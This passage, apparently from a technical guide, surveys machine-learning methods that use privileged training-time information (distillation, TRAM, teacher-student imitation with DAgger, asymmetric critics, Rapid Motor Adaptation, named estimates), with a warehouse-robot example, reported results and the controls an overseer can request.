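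Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM, a 2022 method by Collier and colleagues for training on unreliable labels. A TRAM network has shared layers and two outputs, one of which also receives the privileged information. Only that output trains the shared layers, and developers use the other at deployment. In the original demonstration, 30% of the labels came from an annotator who answered at random, and the privileged information identified those labels. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it learned equally fast when Provodin and colleagues replaced the privileged information with zeros, which suggests the network's design caused the speedup. After enough training, TRAM and the ordinary network converged to the same curve, which the random labels had distorted.

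The final comparison of the methods used four real datasets and averaged the results over ten runs. In the shopping dataset, the task was to predict purchases, and x\* recorded whether the customer had clicked on the item or put it in the basket. The scores for shopping and heart disease measure how well the model ranks cases, from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. The scores for the other two datasets are the percentage of correct predictions.

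| Task | Without x\* | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teachers' scores show that x\* was informative in every task, yet neither method measurably improved a model that had only x. Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence, theoretical or empirical, that learning with privileged information works in realistic settings, though they don't claim to have shown that it can't. Three of the datasets have roughly 90,000 to 900,000 records, enough for an ordinary model to learn most of what it can from x, so the results don't settle how much x\* would help someone with 200 real examples.

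For developers with a simulator, the strongest argument against using privileged information is that they could generate more data instead. Another 2,000 simulated stops may cost less than building a teacher. Privileged information is more likely to be worth using where examples stay expensive, such as stops on real floors whose friction an engineer has measured.

### Newer evidence

Two papers from 2026 make a more favourable case. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, propose a way to estimate the value of x\* from training data alone. They separate its potential, the gain for a model that could keep x\* in use, from the part that survives when x\* is gone. To measure the potential, they take all candidate models, weighted by their plausibility before training, and average exp(−λr). Here r is a model's error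 on the training data and λ sets how heavily errors count (it is unrelated to the imitation weight). With Z for the average without x\* and Z\* for the average with it, the measure is

ΔZ = log Z\* − log Z

A positive ΔZ means the model with x\* has the lower guaranteed upper bound on its error. For a deployable model, ΔZ should also exceed λ times the amount by which removing x\* raises the training error.

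In their first test, a model had to locate two overlapping clusters from eight points, and x\* gave the cluster of each point. Across different amounts of overlap, ΔZ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement on test data. In the second, a model learned a circular boundary from 50 examples, with wrong labels near the edge, and x\* was a noisy measurement of each example's distance to the edge. As the noise in x\* increased, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy fell to zero together.

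These tests support using ΔZ to rank candidate variables, but not yet to decide whether one is worth using. In the cluster test, ΔZ can never be positive, because a point and its cluster together cannot be more probable than the point alone. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that both tests used error measures outside the theorem's conditions, and that Z may be difficult to compute for large models. The tests also used eight and 50 examples, which is within the range where Provodin and colleagues agree that x\* can help.

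Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, work on a much larger scale. They train models on many synthetic tables, and the models can then find outliers in a new table without further training. As with a simulator, the developers know the program that generated each training table. Ding and Akoglu encode that program as x\* and train part of the network to reconstruct the encoding from the table. During training they gradually replace the true encoding with the reconstruction, so that the model learns to handle the reconstruction errors that will occur at deployment.

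They compared a ten-layer model of this kind with a baseline that had no x\*, using datasets that included 57 real ones. The privileged model's results after 650 passes through the training data did not differ significantly from the baseline's after 920 (p = 0.299), and its results after 700 did not differ significantly from the baseline's after 1,050 (p = 0.119). This suggests that the privileged model needs about 30% fewer passes, although a non-significant difference does not prove equality and the count omits the separate training of the program encoder. The benefit disappeared when they encoded the same programs with off-the-shelf language models, so the additional inputs alone do not seem to explain it.

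Part of the extra information was not privileged, because the model also received summary statistics that it can compute for any new table. In a further test, 100 such statistics alone did about as well as the true parameters of the generating program. Developers should therefore check whether a better summary of x would achieve the same gain, since they could keep using the summary after release.

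Results for language models are also mixed. *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, cites recent findings that privileged teachers can bias a student's solutions or produce unstable gains, and that more privileged information is not necessarily better.

### Controls to ask for

A reviewer who reads that privileged information (x\*) improved a model should ask for three comparisons. The most basic is with a model of the same architecture, trained on the same examples without x\*. Ideally, the developers repeat this comparison with several amounts of data to show whether a larger training set would have closed the gap.

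Another comparison is the full method with x\* shuffled, so that each example carries the privileged information of some other example. The developers must retrain the teacher on the shuffled data. The teacher can learn little from it beyond how common each answer is, so its soft labels will be nearly the same for every example. If the student still improves, the gain comes from softer targets or from the design of the network, as it did with the robot arm and TRAM. For example, if the stopping classifier scores 94% without x\*, 96% with it and 96% with it shuffled, the stopping distances have contributed nothing.

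The comparison must also give both sides equal training time and tuning, and count the teacher's training as part of the student's. Distillation adds two settings, T and λ, so developers may try more runs to tune them. If chance moves a test score by about one percentage point from run to run, the best of 20 equally good runs will typically beat their average by nearly two points. Developers should choose the settings on data separate from the test set and report the spread over repeated runs.

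An overseer can have all of these comparisons rerun in the simulator, where every example has a label. A better test score, however, doesn't give the overseer a new way to check individual decisions after release. A classifier that is right 97% of the time instead of 95% makes fewer mistakes in the warehouse, but its output doesn't show which answers are wrong. The correcting function in SVM+ estimates how hard each example is, which would help the overseer decide which answers to check, but it needs the privileged information x\*, which is missing at deployment.

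## Choosing how a robot's training uses the simulator's state

A policy's actions, unlike the stopping classifier's answers, change what the robot observes next, and a bad decision at the entrance to an aisle may not cause a collision until the robot reaches the far end. Training a policy therefore takes more than matching inputs to correct answers, and developers can use the simulator's state at several points in the process.

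Developers commonly use the simulator's state in four ways. They can train a teacher with the state and have a student copy the teacher. They can give the state to a critic, a second network that scores the policy's actions during training. They can compress the state into a short code that the robot later re-estimates from its own movements. Or they can train the robot to estimate named quantities, such as its speed, alongside the policy. All four methods produce a policy that runs on observations alone, but an overseer has different things to check for each.

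### Teacher and student

Chen and colleagues set the pattern in 2019 with their simulated car. A car that learns directly from camera images has to learn to interpret them and to drive at the same time. They separated the two tasks:

1. A hand-written autopilot, which reads the simulator's records, drives for about four hours.
2. A teacher learns to imitate the autopilot. Its inputs are a seven-layer map of the road and traffic, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left". Its output is a series of points to steer towards, and its loss is the distance between those points and the autopilot's actual path.
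3. A student learns to imitate the teacher. It receives the image from one forward-facing camera in place of the map, and its loss is the distance between its points and the teacher's.
4. The student drives in the simulator while the teacher supplies the correct points for every situation the student reaches. The student trains on these too.

After training, the developers discard the teacher and the map.

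Adding a teacher did not help when the student still learned only from the autopilot's recorded driving. In an unfamiliar town and weather, a student that learned directly from the recordings completed 20% of its routes, and one that learned from a teacher on the same recordings completed 16%. The improvement came when the teacher gave answers that a recording cannot provide. Success rose to 64% when the teacher corrected the student's own driving, to 96% when it instead supplied points for every possible command, such as a right turn in the middle of a left turn, and to 100% when it did both.

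That benchmark counted a run as successful if the car arrived in time, even if it had hit something or run a red light. On a stricter benchmark that counted collisions, the student succeeded on 85% of routes in dense traffic. After an update to the simulator's graphics and pedestrians, the student succeeded on 39% and the teacher on 45%, so the teacher already had most of the shortfall. As Lee stresses in lecture notes, the student is the policy that has to pass the final evaluation, so an overseer should ask for the student's results, not the teacher's.

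DAgger (dataset aggregation) is the general method of correcting the student on its own driving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to stop errors from compounding. Even if a student chooses the wrong action on only a small fraction ε of the steps in the teacher's runs, one mistake can take it into a situation the teacher never reached, where it is likely to make another. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. With ε = 1% and T = 100, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, which would mean a mistake at every step.

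The warehouse robot could fail in this way, because its teacher's speed always reveals the friction. A student can match the teacher's runs perfectly by keeping whatever speed it already has. When it drives by itself, it may enter a slippery aisle at 2.0 m/s and keep that speed, because its training data contained no such case.

In each round of DAgger, the current student runs in the simulator, the teacher labels each state the student reached with the correct action, and the developers retrain the student on all the data collected so far. The warehouse data would soon include fast entries into slippery aisles, labelled "slow down". Ross and colleagues prove that the student's extra cost is at most about u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards, and ε is the error of the best available student on the collected data. The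 guarantee is weak for irreversible mistakes, because u can be as large as the cost of a whole run. The error ε stays above zero if the student cannot infer what the teacher acts on, and the performance lost for this reason is called the imitation gap.

Lee and colleagues used the same scheme for their walking robot in 2020, but their teacher learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. One part of the teacher compresses the privileged information into a vector l, and another computes the action a from l and the robot's measurements. The student receives the last two seconds of measurements and minimises

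(a_teacher − a_student)² + (l_teacher − l_student)²

on runs that it generates itself. The second term trains the student to reconstruct the teacher's summary of the terrain as well as its action. Under a steady sideways push, a student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than one with a single step of memory.

A similar network trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher did not learn to balance or walk. Song and colleagues cite later successes without privileged information, so this failure does not show that a teacher is necessary.

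### A critic that receives the state

Developers can also use the state without training a teacher. Many reinforcement learning methods train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which estimates future reward. Only the actor goes onto the robot, so the critic can use information that the robot will lack. This setup is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the actor's weights:

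∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ × Q(hₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the expected total reward, h is the history of observations and actions, and π(a | h) is the probability that the actor chooses action a. Q(h, a) is the future reward to expect after that choice. The factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula makes actions with a higher Q more likely. In practice, developers often replace Q with the score

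δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for the current step and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. The score is positive if the step turned out better than the critic's estimate.

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced a critic that bases its estimate on the simulator's state alone. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that such a critic can bias the actor's training. The state determines how the world will respond to the robot's actions, but the robot chooses those actions based on what it has observed, so two robots in the same state may act differently if they have observed different things.

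For example, the warehouse robot might brake briefly to test the floor, with a penalty of 0.01 for lost time. If the test is always right, a robot that has tested a slippery floor will slow down and stop in time, while one that has not will overshoot. But once the robot is back at its earlier speed, the simulator's state is almost the same as before the test. With γ set to 1, a critic that receives only the state gives both moments the same value v, so the score for testing is −0.01 + v − v = −0.01. Training then makes the robot test less often. If the critic also receives the history, its estimate on a slippery floor rises after the test and the score becomes positive.

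Baisero and Amato prove that the state-only estimate is generally biased. For a policy with memory, it is often not well defined, because the same state can follow histories of any length. The estimate is unbiased if every observation reveals the whole state and the policy uses only the latest observation. This was effectively true in Pinto's experiments, where the camera had a clear view of the entire workspace.

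Their remedy is a critic that receives both history and state. Its value, averaged over the states that fit the history, is exactly the value the gradient needs:

E[ V(h, s) | h ] = V(h)

They tested the critics on eight simulated navigation tasks that required gathering or remembering information. The state-only critic was competitive in just one. In two of the tasks, the agent had to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork was safe, and only the critic with both inputs produced a policy that solved them.

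Developers do not need to give the critic the full state. Ebi, Lambrechts and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, proved that any signal i that depends on the state, such as the friction alone, leaves the gradient unbiased:

E[ Q(h, i, a) | h ] = Q(h, a)

The critic must still receive the history. The signal must also describe the state at the moment of the decision. Friction qualifies, but the length of the stop that follows does not, because it depends on the action the robot chose.

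The equation shows how a critic that receives the friction can train an actor that does not. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for driving fast and stopping in time, 0 for overshooting, and 0.9 for driving slowly on any floor. After the slip sensor fires once, 27% of floors are slippery. The critic scores driving fast as 1 on the dry floors and 0 on the slippery ones, an average of 0.73, so the actor learns to drive slowly. Before any braking, the average for driving fast is 0.98, so the actor learns to drive fast. The actor thus learns the best action given its uncertainty about the friction, whereas a teacher that receives the friction would label 73% of the single-firing cases "fast".

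Since all these signals are unbiased, developers can choose the most useful ones. Ebi and colleagues propose testing for statistical dependence before training and measuring afterwards how much a signal improved the critic's predictions. In their experiments, carefully chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

The privileged critic helps even though it gives the same gradient on average. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) attribute part of the benefit to the policy's limited memory. A policy usually keeps a summary of its history, such as the last few seconds of readings. They use the term aliasing for cases where histories with different beliefs lead to the same summary. For example, once a sensor firing has dropped out of memory, the summary may imply a 2% chance of a slippery floor where the full history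 implies 27%.

For a critic that receives only the summary, the proven limit on error includes a term that grows with the gap between the two beliefs, 0.25 in this example. More updates do not shrink this term, but it disappears if the critic also receives the state. The proof assumes that the critic is linear in a fixed set of features and that the policy summarises the history by a fixed rule, while most robots use neural networks that learn both the features and the rule. The limit on the actor's performance also has another term, which can be larger when the critic receives the state. The theory therefore explains why giving the critic the state is likely to help, but does not guarantee that it will.

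Many recent walking robots are trained this way. *PALo* (2025) gives its critic the ground height, friction, mass and contact forces, and its actor only the data from the robot's internal sensors. It argues for this method because training a teacher and then a student uses data inefficiently, and the student often performs worse than the teacher. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) warns that an actor with much poorer inputs than its critic may not learn complex behaviour from the reward alone. A teacher can help in such cases because it supplies a correct action at every step, while a critic only scores the actions that the actor tries.

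### A compressed code

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method by Kumar and colleagues, trains a four-legged robot in two phases. It keeps the policy that learned with privileged information and replaces only the input that is missing at deployment.

In the first phase, an encoder compresses 17 environment values into a code of eight numbers. The values describe the payload's mass and position, the strength of 12 motors, friction, and terrain height. The policy receives the code, the robot's own measurements and its previous action, and outputs target angles for 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together, so the code retains whatever helps the robot walk.

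In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to predict the code from the last 0.5 seconds of measurements and actions. This is possible because a joint's response to a command depends on the load and the ground. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted code and the encoder's. The training data come from runs in which the policy uses the module's predictions, for the same reason that DAgger uses the student's runs. On the robot, the module updates the code ten times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second. The developers discard the encoder because the 17 values it needs are not available there.

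In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true code. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of its runs. When it began to slip, at least two of the eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery.

Nothing in the training makes any of the eight numbers equal to a physical value, and Kumar and colleagues do not require it. Different physical values can produce the same movement. For example, a 100 kg robot with a driving force of 200 newtons accelerates at 2 m/s², and so does a 90 kg robot with 180 newtons. An observer can calculate the ratio of force to mass from the robot's movements, but not either number separately, and the ratio may be enough for the policy to control the robot. The meaning of the eight numbers can also change when the developers retrain the system, because a new policy can learn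 a different code that works equally well.

The code may also be impossible to recover fully. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) compressed 147 environment values into a code of eight numbers for a two-legged robot. The module predicted this code too inaccurately even with about two seconds of history, and the policy performed worse because it had learned with perfect codes. The researchers therefore froze the module and trained the policy further on the imperfect codes. In a separate simulator, this reduced the robot's error in following a commanded forward speed from 0.091 to 0.085.

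### Named estimates

The most transparent method is to estimate named physical quantities and give them to the policy as inputs. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) trains three networks together. An estimator predicts the robot's state from its observations. The actor receives the observations and the prediction, while the critic receives the observations and the true state. Developers usually train the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the simulator's value. Because the actor learns with imperfect predictions from the start, it does not need the extra training that the two-legged robot needed. After training, the developers discard the critic and run the estimator and actor on the robot.

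Early experiments suggested that named estimates perform worse than other methods. Chen and colleagues trained one network to reconstruct the map from the camera image and another to drive from the reconstruction. The car completed only 30% to 65% of its routes, depending on the conditions and the training data, while their ordinary student completed all of them. The reconstruction was good on recorded driving but failed in slightly unfamiliar situations. Adding disturbed driving to the data improved the results, so some of the deficit came from the data rather than the named map. Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with a system that estimated the 17 environment values directly, and that system succeeded in only 56.5% of simulated runs.

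A newer comparison is more favourable to named estimates. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gave one policy predicted physical parameters of the robot's body and another a predicted code. In simulation, both approached the performance of a policy that received the true parameters. When the researchers locked a leg of the real robot and added a 5 kg load, the robot changed its gait. Using named estimates may therefore reduce performance only slightly, at least for properties of the body that strongly affect how the robot moves. The result is weaker evidence about quantities that have no detectable effect until the robot does something specific, such as braking in the case of friction.

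### How recent robots combine the methods

Most recent robots combine these methods. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) uses three. A student first learns to copy a teacher's actions and to reconstruct the privileged values from 100 steps of history. Reinforcement learning with a privileged critic then lets the student improve on the behaviour it copied from the teacher, which had more information.

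*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) instead limits what the teacher receives. The teacher's actor gets only quantities the student can infer, and information such as the height of the ground under the feet goes to the teacher's critic. A better-informed actor would learn faster and perform better, but the student could not reproduce its behaviour.

An actor may not need a separate teacher to learn a useful code. *PTLD* (2026), a study of robot hands, trains an actor with a privileged critic and adds a loss that makes the actor's internal code resemble the critic's. In simulation, this single stage performed about as well as learning the code in two stages. Combining methods also makes comparisons harder to interpret. *CARO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, gives a privileged critic to every method it tests, including its version of RMA, so it compares different actors but does not test the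 effect of having a privileged critic.

Results on real hardware can differ from those in simulation. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) tested its own implementation of RMA on a real humanoid, which walked unsteadily, often leaned forward and frequently needed support hardware to recover. The paper's own method, which also uses a code but tunes it on the real robot, performed clearly better. The comparison favours tuning on hardware, but it does not show which of the four methods is best without such tuning.

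For the warehouse robot, a critic that receives both the history and the friction is a sensible starting point, because it trains the robot to act well while the friction is still uncertain. If learning from the reward alone fails, the developers can train the robot first with a teacher and then with the critic. They can also add a named friction estimate for the overseer.

### What each method leaves to inspect

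| Method | Runs on the robot | Discarded | Available to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | Student | Teacher | Comparison with the teacher's actions, in simulation only |
| Privileged critic | Actor | Critic | The actor's actions |
| Compressed code | Policy and adaptation module | Encoder | Numbers without physical units |
| Named estimates | Policy and estimator | Critic, if used | Estimates in physical units |

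The privileged critic needs information that is missing in the warehouse, so developers cannot run it there as a monitor. The correcting function in SVM+ has the same limitation at deployment.

A student's internal signals can still contain information about the privileged values. After training their walking robot, Lee and colleagues froze the student and trained a decoder, a separate network that reconstructs the terrain, contacts and outside forces from those signals. The decoder also estimates its uncertainty for most of these quantities. When a front foot hit a step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height ahead rose, and so did its uncertainty. This shows that the student's signals contained information about the step, but not that the student used it. A separate analysis gave some evidence that it did, because the height of the robot's next steps remained sensitive to measurements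 from the moment of impact.

An overseer reading a compressed code can see that its numbers changed when the robot reached a new surface, but cannot tell from them whether the surface was too slippery for the robot's speed. The overseer could train a decoder to estimate friction from the code, but would then have to check the decoder as well, and check it again after every retraining.

A technician can check a named friction estimate with an instrument. The overseer should also test in the simulator whether the actor responds to the estimate, because the actor receives the raw observations too and may ignore the estimate. If someone changes an estimate of 0.8 to 0.1 and the robot continues at 2.0 m/s, the estimate doesn't explain its speed. The overseer should run this test after the last stage of training, because further reinforcement learning can change what the estimator's output means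 unless the developers keep training the estimator against the simulator's values.

Even a well-trained estimate can mislead if it is a single number. An estimator that minimises squared error outputs the average over the belief. After the slip sensor fires once, this average is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.61, although no floor in the warehouse has a friction of 0.61. With that figure, the stopping formula gives a distance of 0.73 m at 2.0 m/s, so a rule that uses the estimate would allow full speed despite a 27% chance of overshooting. The estimator should instead output the probability of each kind of floor. An overseer can then check these probabilities by having a technician measure a sample of the floors given a 27% chance of being slippery, about 27% of which should be slippery.

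## Finding what the student could not learn from its teacher

Just as the friction estimate of 0.61 averages over two kinds of floor, a student averages its teacher's actions over states that it cannot tell apart. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a student which imitates as well as its observations allow learns

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o]

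For each observation o, this is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all states s that produce o, weighted by how often each state occurs in training.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. The term also covers the resulting loss of performance, which matters more to an overseer. Two policies can differ widely without harm, as when they pass an obstacle on different sides, but a difference that looks negligible on average can cause a collision.

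### A small error with a long stopping distance

Suppose the warehouse student has no evidence about the friction before it brakes, and its developers train it to minimise the squared difference between its speed and the teacher's. The teacher drives at 2.0 m/s on the 98% of floors that are dry and at 1.2 m/s on the rest, so the student drives everywhere at

0.98 × 2.0 + 0.02 × 1.2 = 1.98 m/s

The student's speed is wrong by 0.02 m/s on dry floors and 0.78 m/s on slippery ones. The root-mean-square error over all floors is only 0.11 m/s, less than 6% of the usual speed, but the robot needs 2.4 m to stop on a slippery floor.

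Neither more training data nor DAgger would change this result, because the teacher's labels would still be 2.0 on some floors and 1.2 on others, and nothing in the observations would distinguish the two.

A slip sensor only partly closes the gap. After the sensor fires once during braking, the probability of a slippery floor is 27% and the student's averaged speed is 1.79 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 2.0 m if the floor is slippery. After two firings, the probability is 87%, the speed is 1.31 m/s and the distance is 1.13 m, which is still too long. The averaged speed falls below the safe limit of 1.22 m/s only when the probability exceeds about 98%. Squared error penalises a speed 0.1 m/s too high as much as one 0.1 m/s too low, although only the first can cause a collision.

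### Tests that the teacher never makes

The student could estimate the floor's friction by braking briefly at the entrance to the aisle. The teacher never does this, because it receives the friction as an input and a test would only slow it down. The training data therefore contain no test-braking for the student to imitate, however many situations the teacher labels.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns a reward of 1, opening the tiger's door earns 0, and listening first subtracts 0.1. A teacher that knows the tiger's location opens the correct door without listening. Its student learns to pick a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, whereas listening first would earn 0.9.

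In the warehouse, a test can prevent most overshoots while barely raising the average reward. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the critic, that the robot earns 1 for driving fast and stopping in time, 0 for overshooting and 0.9 for driving slowly, and that a test reduces the reward by 0.01. A student that drives fast everywhere earns 0.980 on average and overshoots on 200 of 10,000 floors. A student that brakes once as a test, and slows down if the sensor fires, earns 0.981 and overshoots on 20. If the developers scored each overshoot as −10 instead of 0, the averages would be 0.78 without the test and 0.96 with it.

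Further training on the reward does not always correct habits that the student learned by imitation. In another puzzle, by Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student can find only by trial and error. There are also three unlocked doors. One gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2, and the good door changes between attempts. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. A student that imitates this teacher picks an unlocked door at random and averages −0.67. If it then trains on the reward, it has to unlearn this habit and also find the code by chance. In their experiments with this kind of puzzle, pure imitation scored −0.59, combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning −0.17, and reinforcement learning alone 0. Training first with a teacher and then with a critic is therefore risky when the student needs a test that the teacher can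 skip.

Their own method, ADVISOR, decides situation by situation whether to follow the teacher. It adds a second output to the student's network, which learns only to imitate. Where this output reproduces the teacher's action, the student imitates too, and elsewhere it learns mostly from the reward. The weight on imitation is

w = exp(−α × d)

where d is the difference between the teacher's action probabilities and the imitator's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. ADVISOR scored 1 on the puzzle. In a simulated task of navigating to a given point, it succeeded in 88.2% of runs, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. In a task of finding a named type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, with 31.6% against 29.9%.

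Developers can use the same quantity d as a diagnostic, whichever training method they choose. A large d marks a situation where the imitator cannot reproduce what the teacher does, although the cause may be too little training, as with the predictors of hidden variables.

### Taking privileges away from a driving teacher

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed a strong driving teacher so that a student could imitate it more easily. Developers of simulated driving had long tried to build the best possible teacher, assuming that its students would improve with it. The teacher in *LEAD* is a hand-written program that drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with access to the exact positions and speeds of all other traffic. The student drives from cameras and LiDAR.

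They identified three asymmetries between the two:

- **Visibility.** The teacher reacts to vehicles and pedestrians that the student's sensors do not detect, for example behind an obstacle.
- **Uncertainty.** The teacher has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can drive safely with very small margins. The student has only rough estimates and needs larger ones.
- **Intent.** The teacher follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single target point ahead and cannot always tell which lane changes the route requires.

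The same visibility problem could arise in a warehouse if the teacher can see a person behind a shelf and the student can't. If the teacher brakes for the hidden person, the student gets an example of braking for no visible reason. The more dangerous examples come from the many runs in which nobody is there, because the teacher passes the shelf at full speed and the student learns to do the same at blind corners.

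Nguyen and colleagues reduced the first two asymmetries by changing the teacher's rules. The new teacher ignores traffic and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, adjusted for weather and time of day. It brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and it slows down at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across the path of oncoming vehicles, it treats them as larger than they are. They also capped the teacher's speed at the usual speed of the surrounding traffic, because the student does not receive the speed limit.

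The same student network then learned from the same amount of data from each teacher. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes of about 2 km, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three trained students. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The teacher's own score stayed at 73 even though its route completion fell from 100% to 93%, so it must have committed fewer infractions per route. On a benchmark of much shorter routes, the student's score rose less, from 83.6 to 84.9.

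The teacher's score therefore did not predict how well it would teach. Because the researchers changed all the rules at once, the experiment doesn't show which rule mattered most.

The asymmetry of intent remained, and the researchers reduced it by redesigning the student. Feeding in the target point differently raised the score to 40.7, and using three target points instead of one raised it to 42.1. With more data, more sensors and a larger image network, the best student reached 62. The researchers attribute much of the remaining shortfall to training only on recorded driving, which gives a student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

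### A limit on the loss, and why randomness matters

Song and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance a student can lose by imitation. It depends on the decodability error ε, the average probability that the student's belief gives to states other than the likeliest one. Over a run of H steps,

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

J is the expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula applies to an ideal student that computes its belief exactly, samples a state from that belief, and does what the teacher would do in that state. For a real student, the formula needs another term for errors in the student's belief.

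When the warehouse robot chooses its speed once at the entrance to an aisle, ε is 0.02 and the limit on the loss is 0.04. With the rewards above, the ideal student loses about 0.02. Over a shift of 25 aisles, the limit grows to 1, which is the entire reward, so it no longer rules anything out. Even for one aisle, the robot could overshoot on every slippery floor and stay within the limit of 0.04.

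The sum stays small if the errors shrink quickly during a run. Song and colleagues show when this happens in a simplified model, where each observation identifies the state except with a small probability δ. If the world is deterministic, meaning the state and action determine the next state, evidence accumulates and the total loss stays proportional to δ however long the run is. If the state also changes at random, old observations become less useful for identifying the current state. The student may face a new error of about δ at every step, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to δ × H.

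If an aisle's friction never changes, every braking adds evidence about it, as in the deterministic case. But if a leaking pipe can wet the floor at any moment, a dry reading from an hour ago is weak evidence about the floor now. A longer memory doesn't solve this for a student that imitates its teacher, because the teacher's action still depends on a state that nobody could infer.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher has less trouble with randomness, because it does not need to reproduce a teacher's choice. It only needs the belief formed from recent observations to be close to the belief formed from the full history. In the simplified model, the proven upper bound on the difference between these beliefs shrinks with every extra observation, whether or not the world is random. If δ is 1%, each extra observation multiplies the bound by about 0.28.

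Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid controlled from camera images. Without added randomness, DAgger performed best on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Imitating only recorded runs of the teacher was competitive for the walker but not for the dog or humanoid, which are harder to control. The researchers then added random noise to every motor command of the dog and humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it at the higher levels. Giving the policy more past images made training longer and sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but it did not help DAgger.

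These results fit the theory, but the reinforcement learning in this comparison used no privileged information, so the comparison does not show how DAgger compares with a privileged critic. The tasks also did not require the robot to gather information, so they do not cover the problem of test-braking.

The experiments also showed that a teacher trained for the student's exact conditions may not be the best one. The researchers trained teachers with five levels of motor noise and had students imitate each one in a simulator with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

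A likely reason is that a teacher whose commands are carried out with small errors has to choose actions that still work despite those errors. Such a teacher tends to act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states still chooses roughly the right action. Consistent with this, students predicted the actions of the better teachers more accurately. The noisier teachers no longer helped when the student's simulator had no noise.

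Motor noise would probably not help the warehouse student much. A dry floor and a slippery one may look the same on camera but require very different speeds, and a teacher that receives the friction would still drive at very different speeds on them.

### Adjusting the teacher while the student learns

LEAD needed people to work out which privileges to remove. Other methods adjust the teacher automatically by training it together with the student. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever its action differs from the student's:

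reward for the teacher = task reward − λ × D(teacher, student)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student could not imitate it. A second training term moves the teacher's actions directly towards the student's.

Computing D at every step would normally require a camera image for the student each time, which is slow to simulate. A third network avoids this by predicting the student's action from the teacher's inputs. Keeping this network up to date requires rendering images for only a sample of the situations.

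In one task, only the teacher could tell a maze's safe paths from lava. An ordinary teacher went through the maze, and its students failed to follow. The adjusted teacher walked around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test. In another task, a simulated drone had to avoid four pillars. Its teacher received the distance to each pillar, while the student had a camera with a limited field of view. All the teachers succeeded in more than 98% of runs.

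| Training of the drone's student | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating recorded runs of the teacher | 5% |
| DAgger | 8% |
| New network design, teacher not adjusted | 38% |
| New network design, teacher adjusted | 46% |

The adjusted teacher learned to turn the drone so that its camera faced the direction of flight, which let the student see the pillars. So an adjusted teacher can learn to gather information that only the student needs. But most of the improvement over DAgger came from the network design, in which the teacher and student share the layers that choose the action. The adjustment added eight percentage points, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each method had only three training runs and the unadjusted version had a standard deviation of 11 points.

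Guided Policy Optimization, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the teacher close to the student throughout training. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher slightly.
3. The student imitates the improved teacher.
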